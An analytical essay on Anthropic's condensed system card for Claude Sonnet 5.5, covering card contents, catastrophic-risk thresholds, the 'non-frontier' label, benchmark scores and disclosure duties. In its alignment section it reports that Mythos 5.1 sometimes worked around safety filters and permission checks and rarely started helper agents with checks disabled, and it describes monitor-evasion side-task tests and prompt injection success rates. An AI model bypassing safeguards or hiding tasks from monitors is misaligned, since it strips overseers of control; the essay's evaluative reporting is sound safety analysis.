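# Anthropic's condensed system card for Claude Sonnet 5.5

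## System cards and Claude Sonnet 5.5's place among Anthropic's models

Claude Sonnet 5.5 is a large language model that the American AI company Anthropic released on 28 September 2026. Anthropic published a system card with it, a document that reports a model's capabilities, its safety tests and the developer's reasons for releasing it. This card is shorter than Anthropic's usual ones. The company said it had condensed the card to focus its pre-release testing on its most capable models. How much readers lose depends on what the longer cards contain and where Sonnet 5.5 stands among Anthropic's models.

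Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the model that Sonnet 5.5 replaced, is about 145 pages long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out four weeks before Sonnet 5.5, is more than 200 pages long.

People outside Anthropic do read its system cards. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of a model from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, the blogger thezvi starts with the system card, as with any model that has one, and finds OpenAI's sparse compared with the "giant doorstops" that Anthropic produces. In *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) turned to the Sonnet 5 card to learn how Anthropic was able to release that model without the US government blocking it. According to Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026), the government had abruptly asked Anthropic to take down some of its models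 over security concerns. Willison found his answer in the card's statement that Sonnet 5 was much weaker at cyber tasks than Claude Mythos 5.

Readers like these depend on the card more than they might on an ordinary product's documentation. Anthropic runs most of the evaluations in-house, with some help from outside testers, and runs many of them on versions of the model that it never sells. These include a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, which shows what the model can do when it does not refuse. Anyone can test the finished model after release, but the public has to rely on Anthropic's account of how the other versions performed.

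### What a full card contains

A full card opens with a few pages on training data and test methods, then covers seven areas. The page counts below come from the tables of contents of the Sonnet 5 card and the joint card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

| Area | What Anthropic looks at | Sonnet 5 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) evaluations | Whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe, through weapons, automated research or its own misbehavior | 18 pages | 31 pages |
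| Cyber | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws; protections against misuse of that skill | 7 | 14 |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | Replies to harmful or sensitive requests, including child safety, self-harm, political bias and elections | 18 | 18 |
| Agentic safety | Harmful tasks that users give the model, and attacks on the model while it works | 13 | 13 |
| Alignment | Whether the model behaves as its developer intended, including its honesty | 31 | 49 |
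| Model welfare | The model's reported view of its circumstances, its preferences, signs of distress | 17 | 27 |
| Capabilities | Benchmarks in coding, mathematics, office work, medicine and other fields | 30 | 40 |

The two cards devote the same amount of space to everyday harms and to agents, and differ mainly in how much they cover alignment and catastrophic risk. So Anthropic was already writing less about its less capable models before it condensed the Sonnet 5.5 card. For Sonnet 5, it ran only automated weapons tests and described the welfare assessment as streamlined.

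Alignment takes up the most pages because Anthropic assesses it in several ways. The main one is the automated behavioral audit, in which AI models run and grade large numbers of simulated sessions with the model under test. The cards also cover a review of training transcripts, tests of whether the model can carry out a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, and reports from Anthropic staff, who use a model before its public release. Some of the most specific findings come from this internal use. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks and, very rarely, started helper agents with the permission checks switched off. Anthropic says such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, so a simulated audit could easily miss them. The company judged that the model was trying to finish the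 user's task and had no goal of its own.

For the section on model welfare, Anthropic interviews each model about its situation, offers it choices between tasks, and looks for expressions of distress during training and use. The concern Mythos 5.1 raised most often was that it might answer the interview questions positively only because Anthropic had trained it to.

### The model classes

Anthropic sells its models in classes that rise in size and price. Haiku is the small, fast one, followed by Sonnet, Opus and then Mythos, whose public form is Fable. Developers pay by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Claude Sonnet 5.5* lists input prices per million tokens of $1 for Haiku 4.5, $2 for Sonnet 5.5, $4 for Opus 5.5 and $10 for Fable 5.1. Output costs five times as much as input in every class.

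Mythos and Fable are one model under two names. They share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, but differ in their safeguards, the protections Anthropic adds around a model in use. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has filters that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of those filters in Mythos 5.1, which it offers only to people and organizations it has vetted. Anthropic tests Mythos to learn what the underlying model can do and Fable to learn what an ordinary user will encounter.

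Price is only a rough guide to a model's ability, because the model classes do not all improve together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matches or exceeds Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations, at less than half of Fable's price. A cheaper model can likewise outperform a more expensive one from the previous generation. This makes it harder to sort models into "frontier" and "non-frontier", where "non-frontier" is Anthropic's label for a new model that is not more capable overall than the company's best existing models.

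Customers increasingly use models of every class as agents. An agent takes actions, such as writing and running code or operating websites and apps, rather than only answering questions, according to Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), a website that summarizes selected results from the cards. Axios described Anthropic as betting that its business customers will move from chatting with AI to delegating tasks to it. This change matters for safety testing because a user can set an agent to harmful work, and an outsider can try to take control of an agent by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read.

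### The Responsible Scaling Policy and its thresholds

The first area in every full card is named after the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's policy on assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. Under the RSP, Anthropic commits to testing models regularly against set thresholds and publishing its findings.

Anthropic publishes the findings in two places. A system card covers one release, while a periodic Risk Report assesses all of Anthropic's models together and describes its protections in depth. The most recent Risk Report came out in August 2026 and covers the company's models and actions as of 15 July. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk, the risk that a model causes harm by behaving in ways its developer did not intend, from very low to low. Anthropic has released several models since that cutoff, including Sonnet 5.5, and each one's system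 card updates the Risk Report by explaining whether the new model changes the report's assessment of risk.

To prepare a system card, Anthropic first tests several snapshots of the model, saved at different points in training. It runs automated tests and can add expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, and uplift trials, which measure how much better people perform a task with the model than without it. These human studies take a lot of work, and Anthropic reserves the right to skip them for a model that does not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. According to the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic's experts then pass their analysis to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides how the model bears on the last Risk Report.

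Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1, which covers weapons that already exist, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a given model passes this threshold, so it has treated its recent models as if they do. It therefore protects them with measures including automated filters that screen requests in real time, rewards for people who find holes in the filters, and security against theft of the weights. With these protections, Anthropic considers the remaining risk low, though not negligible.

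CB-2, the higher threshold, concerns new weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use it to go all the way from designing a new agent to dispersing it, when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In Anthropic's red-teaming, experts rate a model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the sort a world-leading expert might offer). Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighboring fields. No expert has yet given any model a 4. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, citing its weak original ideas and its tendency to make mistakes that only a specialist would catch.

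The other two thresholds concern autonomy, and Anthropic calls them threat models. Autonomy threat model 1 is about a misaligned AI in a position of trust. It applies to a model that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that has at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on its own and conceal what it is doing. Such a model could take actions that permanently raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Autonomy threat model 2 applies to a model that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development, energy or AI itself. For AI research, Anthropic checks its own records for a lasting doubling in its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. It also asks whether the model comes close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1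 met neither condition.

Anthropic treats Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and considers autonomy threat model 1 applicable to it, as it did with Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.1. Establishing these two points did not require a long card. The questions left for the card are whether Sonnet 5.5 reaches CB-2 or could automate research, whether its safeguards suit what it can do, and how likely it is to misuse the access users give it.

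### The 2026 releases and what Sonnet 5.5 is for

Sonnet 5.5 arrived in the middle of a quick run of releases:

- **30 June 2026:** Claude Sonnet 5, which became the default model for free and Pro users on the same day.
- **24 July:** Claude Opus 5. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this model, the company judged it no more capable overall than Fable 5, its strongest public model at the time.
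- **1 September:** Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.
- **22 September:** Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) presents as the first model of a new 5.5 family.
- **28 September:** Claude Sonnet 5.5, the second of the family.
- **October:** Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for high-volume work such as summarizing text and browsing the web.

The first five of these releases came within ninety days, or roughly one new system card every three weeks. Sonnet 5.5 followed Opus 5.5 by six days.

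Anthropic means Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 to complement each other. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) recommends Opus 5.5 for complex work that needs careful judgment, and Sonnet 5.5 for well-defined everyday tasks, fixing bugs, and producing documents, slides and spreadsheets. Sonnet 5.5 accepts text and images and writes text. It can take in up to a million tokens at once, as can the current Opus and Fable.

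Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as Sonnet 5. Anthropic first announced those rates for Sonnet 5 as an introductory offer that would rise to $3 and $15 on 1 September, but it dropped the increase in August, according to a note on its *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026). Sonnet 5.5 usually needs fewer tokens for the same job, which Anthropic says saves up to 30% per task. The company also reports that the model produces output at least 30% faster. Developers can use it through Anthropic's own platform or, according to *Claude Sonnet 5.5 gets faster without a price hike* (Pogorelec, 2026), through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

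Most people will encounter Sonnet 5.5 on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, where it has taken over as the free model. Willison (2026), in *Claude Sonnet 5.5*, thought this was the most interesting thing about the release. Sonnet 5.5 has a condensed system card, but anyone can use it without paying. Mythos 5.1, whose card is more than 200 pages long, is available only to customers Anthropic has vetted, and its public counterpart, Fable, costs five times as much per token as Sonnet 5.5.

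## What Anthropic shortened and the reason it gave

Anthropic said it shortened the card so it could focus its pre-release testing on its most capable models. It also said it expects to use the condensed format for future non-frontier models.

Anthropic had released non-frontier models before without condensing their cards. It reported in May 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance its capability frontier, and it reached the same conclusion about Sonnet 5 in June but still gave that model a full-length card. The Opus 4.8 card was detailed enough that Anthropic later corrected section 8.11.3, which had given a limit of one million tokens for a test that had no limit. In September, Anthropic changed its view of how much it needed to do, or to publish, for a model that trails its best.

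### Fewer tests, fewer results or shorter descriptions

A system card can get shorter in several ways. If Anthropic runs fewer tests, nobody knows how the model would have done on the ones it skipped. If it runs the same tests but publishes fewer results, Anthropic knows more about the model than its readers do. If it publishes the same results with less explanation, readers see the scores but have more trouble judging what they mean.

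Anthropic's reason suggests that it ran fewer tests. If it had only wanted to write less, it wouldn't have needed to mention testing, and a shorter card would do little to free up testers for a stronger model. But the reason describes an aim and doesn't specify which tests Anthropic dropped or scaled down.

The human studies of weapons risk are the most likely omission, but leaving them out cannot explain why the Sonnet 5.5 card is shorter than Sonnet 5's. In its Transparency Hub summary for Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic reports three automated tests related to the CB-1 threshold and mentions no human studies. Anthropic also relied on automated weapons tests alone for Sonnet 5, which got a full card. It must therefore have cut something else too, either other tests or part of the write-up.

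There is less evidence about the other two possibilities. In the Hub, Anthropic says it ran additional evaluations on Sonnet 5.5 and refers readers to the card for its "complete publicly reported evaluation results". That wording allows for unpublished results, but Anthropic uses the same sentence for Opus 5.5, so it doesn't indicate a new policy. Anthropic may also have shortened its descriptions of tests, but those of the honesty tests seem to have kept a good deal of detail. Anthropic refers readers to the card for fuller accounts of these tests, and four of them have their own numbered subsections, from 6.3.2.1 to 6.3.2.4.

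### What the card kept

Those section numbers also suggest that Anthropic kept at least part of its usual layout. A full card has an introduction followed by seven areas, with alignment in section 6 and capabilities in section 8. The Sonnet 5.5 card likewise has its honesty tests in section 6 and its capability results in section 8. The section numbers don't indicate how long each section is.

The table compares the testing Anthropic describes for Opus 5.5 with the testing it mentions for Sonnet 5.5. The Opus 5.5 information comes from the executive summary of its system card and from its launch post. The Sonnet 5.5 information comes from the Hub and the introduction to its launch post, so that column may leave out testing reported in the card.

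| Area | Opus 5.5, full card | Sonnet 5.5, condensed card |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk (RSP) | A range of chemical and biological evaluations; internal measures of AI research ability, plus outside testing; alignment risk | Three automated weapons tests; a combined capability index; tests of whether the model can hide a harmful side task; other conclusions drawn from Opus 5.5 |
| Cyber | A suite of internal evaluations; a search for ways around the safeguards | A finding that its skill is comparable to Opus 5's |
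| Safeguards and harmlessness | Single requests and longer conversations on banned uses, child safety, mental health, elections and politics | 1,350 pairs of political requests |
| Agentic safety | Coding and computer use; simulated influence campaigns; several prompt injection evaluations | Harmful coding requests and harmful computer tasks |
| Alignment | The automated behavioral audit, with wider testing on long tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents | The automated behavioral audit; about 4,100 simulated sessions reviewed for misleading behavior; four more honesty tests |
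| Capabilities | Section 8 of the card | Section 8 of the card |

A topic's absence from the right-hand column is weak evidence that the card omits it, because Anthropic highlights different topics in the Hub for different models. It chose political even-handedness and honesty for Sonnet 5.5, conversations about disordered eating for Opus 5.5, and elections and agentic safety for Haiku 5.5. The Hub's summary for Sonnet 5.5 does not mention model welfare, a standard part of a full card, but Anthropic may have chosen not to feature it there.

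The Hub's summary for Sonnet 5.5 does not mention the harmful coding and computer tasks in the table. Anthropic gives Sonnet 5.5's refusal rates on those tasks in the summary for Haiku 5.5, as a point of comparison. Someone who wants the fullest picture of Sonnet 5.5 therefore also has to read about the models released after it.

In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 handled long conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but handled those about tracking and surveillance and about influence operations worse. Its replies to single harmful requests were also slightly less safe, mainly when the requests were about illegal drugs. These changes are small and uneven, and nobody could have predicted them from the model's general ability. If Sonnet 5.5 has similar weak spots, only tests on Sonnet 5.5 itself will find them.

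A shorter card could easily leave out minor faults that many users would notice. For example, according to the alignment summary in the full Sonnet 5 card, the model was slightly more prone to dismissive "wet blanket" replies than the more capable recent models. Some readers may not miss much of what was cut, though. *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes through the same summary and concludes that everything looks similar to other recent Anthropic models.

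Readers also cannot fill the gaps from the Sonnet 5 card, because the two models differ too much in ability. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Anthropic reports 70.6% for Sonnet 5.5 and 10.3% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5.5 is a much closer match. Anthropic reports 167.93 for Sonnet 5.5 and 169.12 for Opus 5.5 on an index that combines many capability tests into one number. The Opus 5.5 card is therefore the better guide to what Sonnet 5.5 might be able to do, although it is a poor guide to how the model behaves.

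### Testing by outsiders

Anthropic had outside evaluators test Opus 5.5 before release. It names two of them in its launch post, Frontier Design and METR, a nonprofit that studies how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. It mentions them right after noting that Opus 5.5 was its first release since calling for "pacing the frontier".

At least some of this work concerned AI research. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 met neither of its conditions for automating that research, and says the outside testing was consistent with that conclusion.

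Anthropic names no outside evaluator of Sonnet 5.5 in the introduction to its launch post or in the Hub's summary. In the introduction, it cites early testers who found the model a better collaborator than Sonnet 5, but that is a customer's judgment, not a safety test. Neither text is a full record of the testing, so someone outside the company may have examined the model before release.

Anthropic argues that Sonnet 5.5 cannot automate AI research because Opus 5.5 cannot, so outside evidence about Opus 5.5 also indirectly supports the conclusion about Sonnet 5.5. That evidence doesn't help answer questions about conduct, such as whether Sonnet 5.5 misleads users or oversteps its permissions, because an evaluator who has only worked with Opus 5.5 has not seen how Sonnet 5.5 behaves.

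Anthropic also used tests that anyone with access to the model can rerun to check the published scores. It used MASK, a public test, to measure whether Sonnet 5.5 sticks to its beliefs under pressure, and its own evaluation of political even-handedness is open source. These checks are useful, but outsiders can run them only after release, and they cannot test versions of the model that Anthropic does not release.

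### Haiku 5.5, the next case

Anthropic had its first chance to follow this plan when Claude Haiku 5.5 came out in October, and it did so for testing. Anthropic says that because Haiku 5.5 "is not at the frontier", it tested the model's chemical and biological abilities only with automated tests, without human experts or participants. It gave the same reason for condensing the Sonnet 5.5 card.

It is less clear whether Anthropic kept to the format for Haiku 5.5. The Hub's summary for that model does not mention the card's length, but neither does the summary for Sonnet 5.5. The section numbers again match the usual layout, with agentic safety in section 5 and capabilities in section 8.

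Anthropic still ran many automated tests on Haiku 5.5. It gave the model 122 cybersecurity requests, half harmful and half legitimate, and ran each one ten times. It also set the model 112 harmful tasks on a computer in a closed-off environment. It tested election topics with 600 single requests and with longer conversations in which another AI model played a user trying to wear Haiku 5.5 down. In one prompt injection evaluation, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan made 200 attempts in each of 54 scenarios, or 10,800 in all. So "fewer tests" seems to mean mainly fewer of the slow, expensive tests that need people.

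Several of the results justify the effort, because nobody could have inferred them from a stronger model:

- **Prompt injection:** On a benchmark that Gray Swan created with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5, compared with 1.0% for Opus 5.5. When Haiku 5.5 was operating a computer through its screen, the figure rose to 24.4%.
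- **Hidden side tasks:** With its reasoning hidden from the monitor, Haiku 5.5 got away with a harmful side task 6% of the time on one test, against 49% for Opus 5.5. This was partly because Haiku 5.5 often declined to try.
- **Biology:** In one part of a test on RNA, Haiku 5.5 predicted the properties of sequences better than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. It did poorly when it had to design new sequences from its predictions.

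The biology result raises the most doubt about testing weaker models less, because the smallest model in the range outdid a frontier model at a narrow scientific task. Anthropic learned this because it had kept the automated test. It did not think the result changed its overall assessment, because Haiku 5.5 did poorly on longer, open-ended research. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgment about how much one skill matters, which human experts would normally help to make.

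Anthropic says that a less capable model can still pose alignment risk, and it assessed that risk separately for Haiku 5.5. For biological weapons, it instead ranked Haiku 5.5's ability below that of Opus 5 and "well below" that of Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, and reasoned that since those models do not reach CB-2, Haiku 5.5 does not either.

This ranking fits poorly with what Anthropic says about Sonnet 5.5. It puts Haiku 5.5 below Opus 5 but well below Sonnet 5.5, which suggests that Sonnet 5.5 is stronger than Opus 5 at this kind of biology. Yet in its summary for Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic estimates that the model's abilities in this area are similar to or below those of Opus 5. The discrepancy may only be loose wording, and the cards may resolve it. It matters somewhat in practice, though, because Anthropic gave Sonnet 5.5 the same biology safeguards as Opus 5 and kept the broader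 ones for Opus 5.5. The less Anthropic tests a model directly, the more it relies on rankings like these, which are hard to check without the scores behind them.

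## What makes a model non-frontier

Anthropic calls a new model non-frontier if it is not more capable overall than its best existing models. A non-frontier model can still beat those models at some skills and keep up with the leading models in the industry. Sonnet 5.5 only narrowly meets this definition. It beats Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents, and only Opus 5.5 placed above it in one outside ranking at launch. Laws on frontier AI have their own definitions, so Anthropic's label does not determine its legal duties.

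Anthropic has also phrased the idea in different ways. It wrote in June that Sonnet 5 "does not advance our capability frontier". In the Transparency Hub, it describes Sonnet 5.5 as "not more capable than our most advanced models" and Haiku 5.5 as not "at the frontier". These phrases are not equivalent, because a model that exactly equals the best one is at the frontier but does not advance it. Haiku 5.5 is far enough behind the best model that both descriptions fit. Sonnet 5.5 is so close to Opus 5.5 that it is hard to say it is not at the frontier, even if it does not advance it.

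The table shows the main scores. The Terminal-Bench and GDPval-AA results come from Constantin's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026). The last row comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, as reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 56 on the Intelligence Index* (2026). The 58 and 38 in that row are calculated from the gaps that Artificial Analysis reported.

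| Test | What it measures | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability index | Many tests combined into one score | 167.93 | 169.12 | Not in the Hub |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding as an agent | 70.6% | 66.4% | 10.3% |
| GDPval-AA | Work tasks from 44 occupations | 1,844 | 1,846 | 1,449 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A set of tests, mostly of agents doing office and coding work | 56 | 58 | 38 |

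### Anthropic's capability index

The capability index is the most direct evidence for the label because it measures overall ability. Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.19 points below Opus 5.5. Both scores are above 100, so the gap is not a difference in the percentage of correct answers. Judging its size requires knowing how far apart Claude models usually are on this scale. The Hub has little information on this; Anthropic reports there that Haiku 5.5 scored "well below" Opus 5.5 but gives no number.

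The Hub also gives no margin of error, so the scores don't show whether Opus 5.5 is reliably ahead, even though they are reported to two decimal places. The lead would be reliable if rerunning the same tests typically moved a model's score by only a tenth of a point, but not if it moved the score by a point or so.

Anthropic's better reason for ranking Opus 5.5 higher is that Sonnet 5.5 did worse on most of the tests. A model that loses most of a large set of comparisons is probably weaker overall, even if many of the losses are small. Anthropic is less precise about the ability to carry out AI research, where it describes Sonnet 5.5 as "broadly similar to or less capable than" Opus 5.5.

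Any single score can hide large differences between skills. In a plain average of ten tests, a model that trails by 2 points on nine and leads by 6 points on the tenth ends up 1.2 points behind, which is about the gap between Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic may well combine its tests differently, but the same thing can happen with any index. So Sonnet 5.5 can be slightly weaker than Opus 5.5 overall and clearly stronger at a particular skill.

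### Individual skills

Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model works as a coding agent on the command line, seems to be a case of this. Sonnet 5.5 scored 4.2 points higher than Opus 5.5 and almost seven times as high as Sonnet 5. The jump from Sonnet 5 is much larger than the improvement on broader measures, so it probably reflects a big gain in one kind of work rather than in everything the model does.

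Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 are practically tied on GDPval-AA. The scores are Elo ratings, which are also used in chess and reflect how often a player beats others. Under the usual Elo formula, Opus 5.5's 2-point lead means it would do better than Sonnet 5.5 in about 50.3% of comparisons. Sonnet 5.5 leads Sonnet 5 by 395 points, so it would win about 91% of the time.

Elo ratings can also shift when new models join the comparison or the test changes. Nine days after the launch, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) listed Sonnet 5.5 at 1,840, 4 points lower than before. That drop is twice the gap between Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, so the order of the two models on this test means very little.

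According to Constantin, Anthropic says Opus 5.5 remains clearly stronger at open-ended work that needs sustained judgment. This is plausible, and benchmarks may understate the gap, since tests of well-defined tasks are easier to write and grade. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5.5 struggled with longer, open-ended research tasks in biology. Length alone does not seem to be the problem, since Anthropic's launch post calls the model strong on long tasks and notes that it is the first Sonnet to beat the video game *Pokémon Red*, which takes many hours, using only screenshots. The game has a fixed goal, whereas a research project requires someone to decide what is worth doing next.

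The results on individual skills matter more for safety than the overall ranking does. Sonnet 5.5 is stronger than Opus 5.5 at some things, so Anthropic can't treat the Opus 5.5 results as an upper limit on Sonnet 5.5's dangerous abilities. Anthropic needs evidence about each of those abilities separately.

### The rest of the industry

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is the best available check on how Sonnet 5.5 compared with other companies' models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5 (Low)*, one recent version combines ten evaluations. The company's tests cover tasks such as fixing open-source software, analyzing spreadsheets, running business operations and reasoning about long medical documents. GDPval-AA is one of the ten evaluations, and a good result on it also raises the index score, so the two are not independent evidence.

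Under a definition like Anthropic's, whether a model counts as frontier depends on who made it as well as on what it can do. Sonnet 5.5 ranked second overall at launch, behind only Anthropic's own Opus 5.5, which had been released six days earlier. If a smaller company had released the same model, it would have been that company's best by a wide margin and would have counted as frontier.

Artificial Analysis has some ties to the companies it ranks. It wrote that it had "supported Anthropic to evaluate Claude Sonnet 5 ahead of release". These ties don't make its scores wrong, and the scores don't help Anthropic's argument here, because they show only a small gap between the non-frontier model and the frontier one.

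### Effort settings

Developers can choose how much effort a Claude model puts into a task, from low to "max". At a higher setting the model usually thinks for longer before it answers, which costs more. The setting can change a score a great deal. Artificial Analysis gives Sonnet 5 a score of 24 at low effort, 38 at max effort and, in *Claude Sonnet 5 (High)*, 32 at high effort. Artificial Analysis revises its index from time to time, which may account for part of this 14-point spread, but the spread is still far larger than the 2 points between Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5.

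Sonnet 5.5's score of 56 is also a max-effort score. 24/7 Wall St. notes that the model produced more output tokens per task at that setting than any model Artificial Analysis had tested before. Anthropic's claim that Sonnet 5.5 usually needs far fewer tokens than Sonnet 5 describes typical work, so it is compatible with this result at the highest setting. Sonnet 5.5 may get close to Opus 5.5 partly by using more tokens.

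A max-effort score overstates what the model can do for a customer at a reasonable price. It is still the right kind of score for a safety assessment, because somebody who wants to misuse a model can pay for the highest effort setting.

However, more effort does not always produce a better result. When Willison asked Sonnet 5.5 at max effort to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, it used all 128,000 of its tokens on thinking and drew nothing, which cost $1.28. One setting lower, it produced a good picture in 41 seconds for less than 6 cents. He had seen Opus 5.5 fail in the same way.

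This weakens the Terminal-Bench comparison somewhat. Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% at its highest effort setting, which may not be its best setting, and Constantin does not give the setting for Sonnet 5.5's 70.6%. The result is good evidence that Sonnet 5.5 can compete with Opus 5.5 at this kind of coding, but weaker evidence that it is better. Scores for both models at every setting, or at the same cost per task, would be more informative.

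### Sonnet 5 and Opus 5

Anthropic had described two earlier models in similar terms but gave both full system cards. Sonnet 5's full card is the harder one to explain, because Sonnet 5 was further from the frontier than Sonnet 5.5 by every measure discussed here.

Sonnet 5 was non-frontier by nearly any definition. It scored 53 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index in use in June. According to The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases*, that tied it for fifth place, behind Claude Fable 5 (60), Claude Opus 4.8 (56), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (55) and Claude Opus 4.7 (54). Sonnet 5 also trailed the Opus and Mythos models on almost all of Anthropic's own benchmarks, and it did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation of AI research.

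Opus 5 was harder to classify. Anthropic judged it "not more capable overall" than Fable 5, and later described Sonnet 5.5 in almost the same way relative to its best models. Opus 5 nonetheless improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in coding, computer use, mathematics and science.

No rule based on capability explains why Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 got full system cards while Sonnet 5.5 got a condensed one. Anthropic's definition puts all three models in the same category. Distance from the frontier can't be the reason, because Sonnet 5 was further behind than Sonnet 5.5 and still got a full card. Model class could explain the full card for Opus 5, which is larger and more expensive, but Sonnet 5 is in the same class as Sonnet 5.5.

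Another possible rule is that a model can have a shorter card if Anthropic has just tested a close relative in full. This fits Sonnet 5.5's short card in September well, because Opus 5.5 had only just come out and has similar overall ability. But the rule would also have justified a short card for Sonnet 5 in June. Anthropic had already tested Opus 4.8, which it found broadly comparable to Sonnet 5 in biology, and Mythos 5, which was well above it. *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses* argued at the time that because Sonnet 5 did not advance the frontier, "we already have robust data on this level of capabilities".

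Sonnet 5.5 most likely got a condensed card because it was the first such model released after Anthropic changed its practice. Anthropic announced the change, and there is nothing improper about it. If so, the condensed card does not reflect anything special about Sonnet 5.5. If Anthropic applies the label as worded, a future model in Opus 5's position should also get a condensed card, even though it would be one of the strongest models the company sells.

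Among the most capable models, the difference between frontier and non-frontier is also small. In September, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 advanced the frontier in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving. Three weeks later, it said Opus 5.5 performed "at the level of Claude Fable 5.1 on most work" and called it the new leading model. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic rates the model's ability in AI research at or slightly above that of Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 got a full card, as a leading model should. If it had scored a little lower, Anthropic could have called it non-frontier and condensed the card, even though the risks would have been almost the same.

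Anthropic itself decides whether a model is frontier, using its own tests. The decision would be easier to check if the company named the measure it uses and said how large a lead makes a model frontier. Giving the margin of error would also help, because a model could cross that threshold by chance.

### How the label ages

"Non-frontier" describes a model's position on the day of its release, and the frontier moves quickly. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5 led its index by four points with a score of 60. Sonnet 5.5's score of 56 does not show that it is the weaker model, because the two scores come from different versions of the index. Sonnet 5's score fell from 53 in June to 38 in September at the same effort setting, although the model had not become worse.

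Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 can both be compared with Sonnet 5. Fable 5 was 7 points ahead of it in June, and Sonnet 5.5 was 18 points ahead in September. A point may not be worth the same in both versions, but the gap is large enough that Sonnet 5.5 is very probably more capable than Fable 5. Fable 5 was Anthropic's strongest public model until the end of August, so Sonnet 5.5 would have been at the frontier then, but it was non-frontier four weeks later.

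The same is happening lower in the range, where Haiku 5.5, the smallest current model, has a rating of 1,620 on GDPval-AA, compared with 1,449 for Sonnet 5 in September. The two ratings may come from slightly different versions of the test, but the 171-point gap is far larger than the 4-point shift in Sonnet 5.5's rating.

This matters because thresholds such as CB-2 are defined by what a model can do, regardless of how it ranks against other models. If every class of model keeps improving, condensed cards will soon cover models stronger than any that has a full card today. However, Anthropic will by then have fully tested an even stronger model, so it will have evidence about that level of ability. How much this helps depends on how similar the two models are.

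Sonnet 5.5's second place in the industry also dates from launch day. Artificial Analysis published the ranking on 28 September, and newer models may have overtaken Sonnet 5.5 by December 2026.

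## What Anthropic's policy and the law require it to publish

None of the rules in force in September 2026 required a long system card for Sonnet 5.5, and Anthropic's own policy did not require a card at all. California requires a report on every model that took more than a fixed amount of computing power to train, regardless of how it ranks against other models. The European Union asks for more testing and documentation, but most of the paperwork goes to regulators. Its code of practice also calls for less when a model is no riskier than one the developer has already assessed.

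Anthropic compares a model with its other models when deciding whether it is a frontier model. California and EU law don't use this comparison, so a model that Anthropic considers non-frontier can still legally be a frontier model.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The policy is voluntary, and it does not require a system card or specify what one must contain. Anthropic's first Risk Report under the current policy describes system cards as "published each time we release a model", which describes the company's practice without committing it to that practice.

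Anthropic commits to publishing a risk analysis of an individual model in two situations. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. The second is when it determines that a model used inside the company could pose risks from misalignment or automated research far above those of any model it has publicly analyzed. In the second case, it has 30 days to publish.

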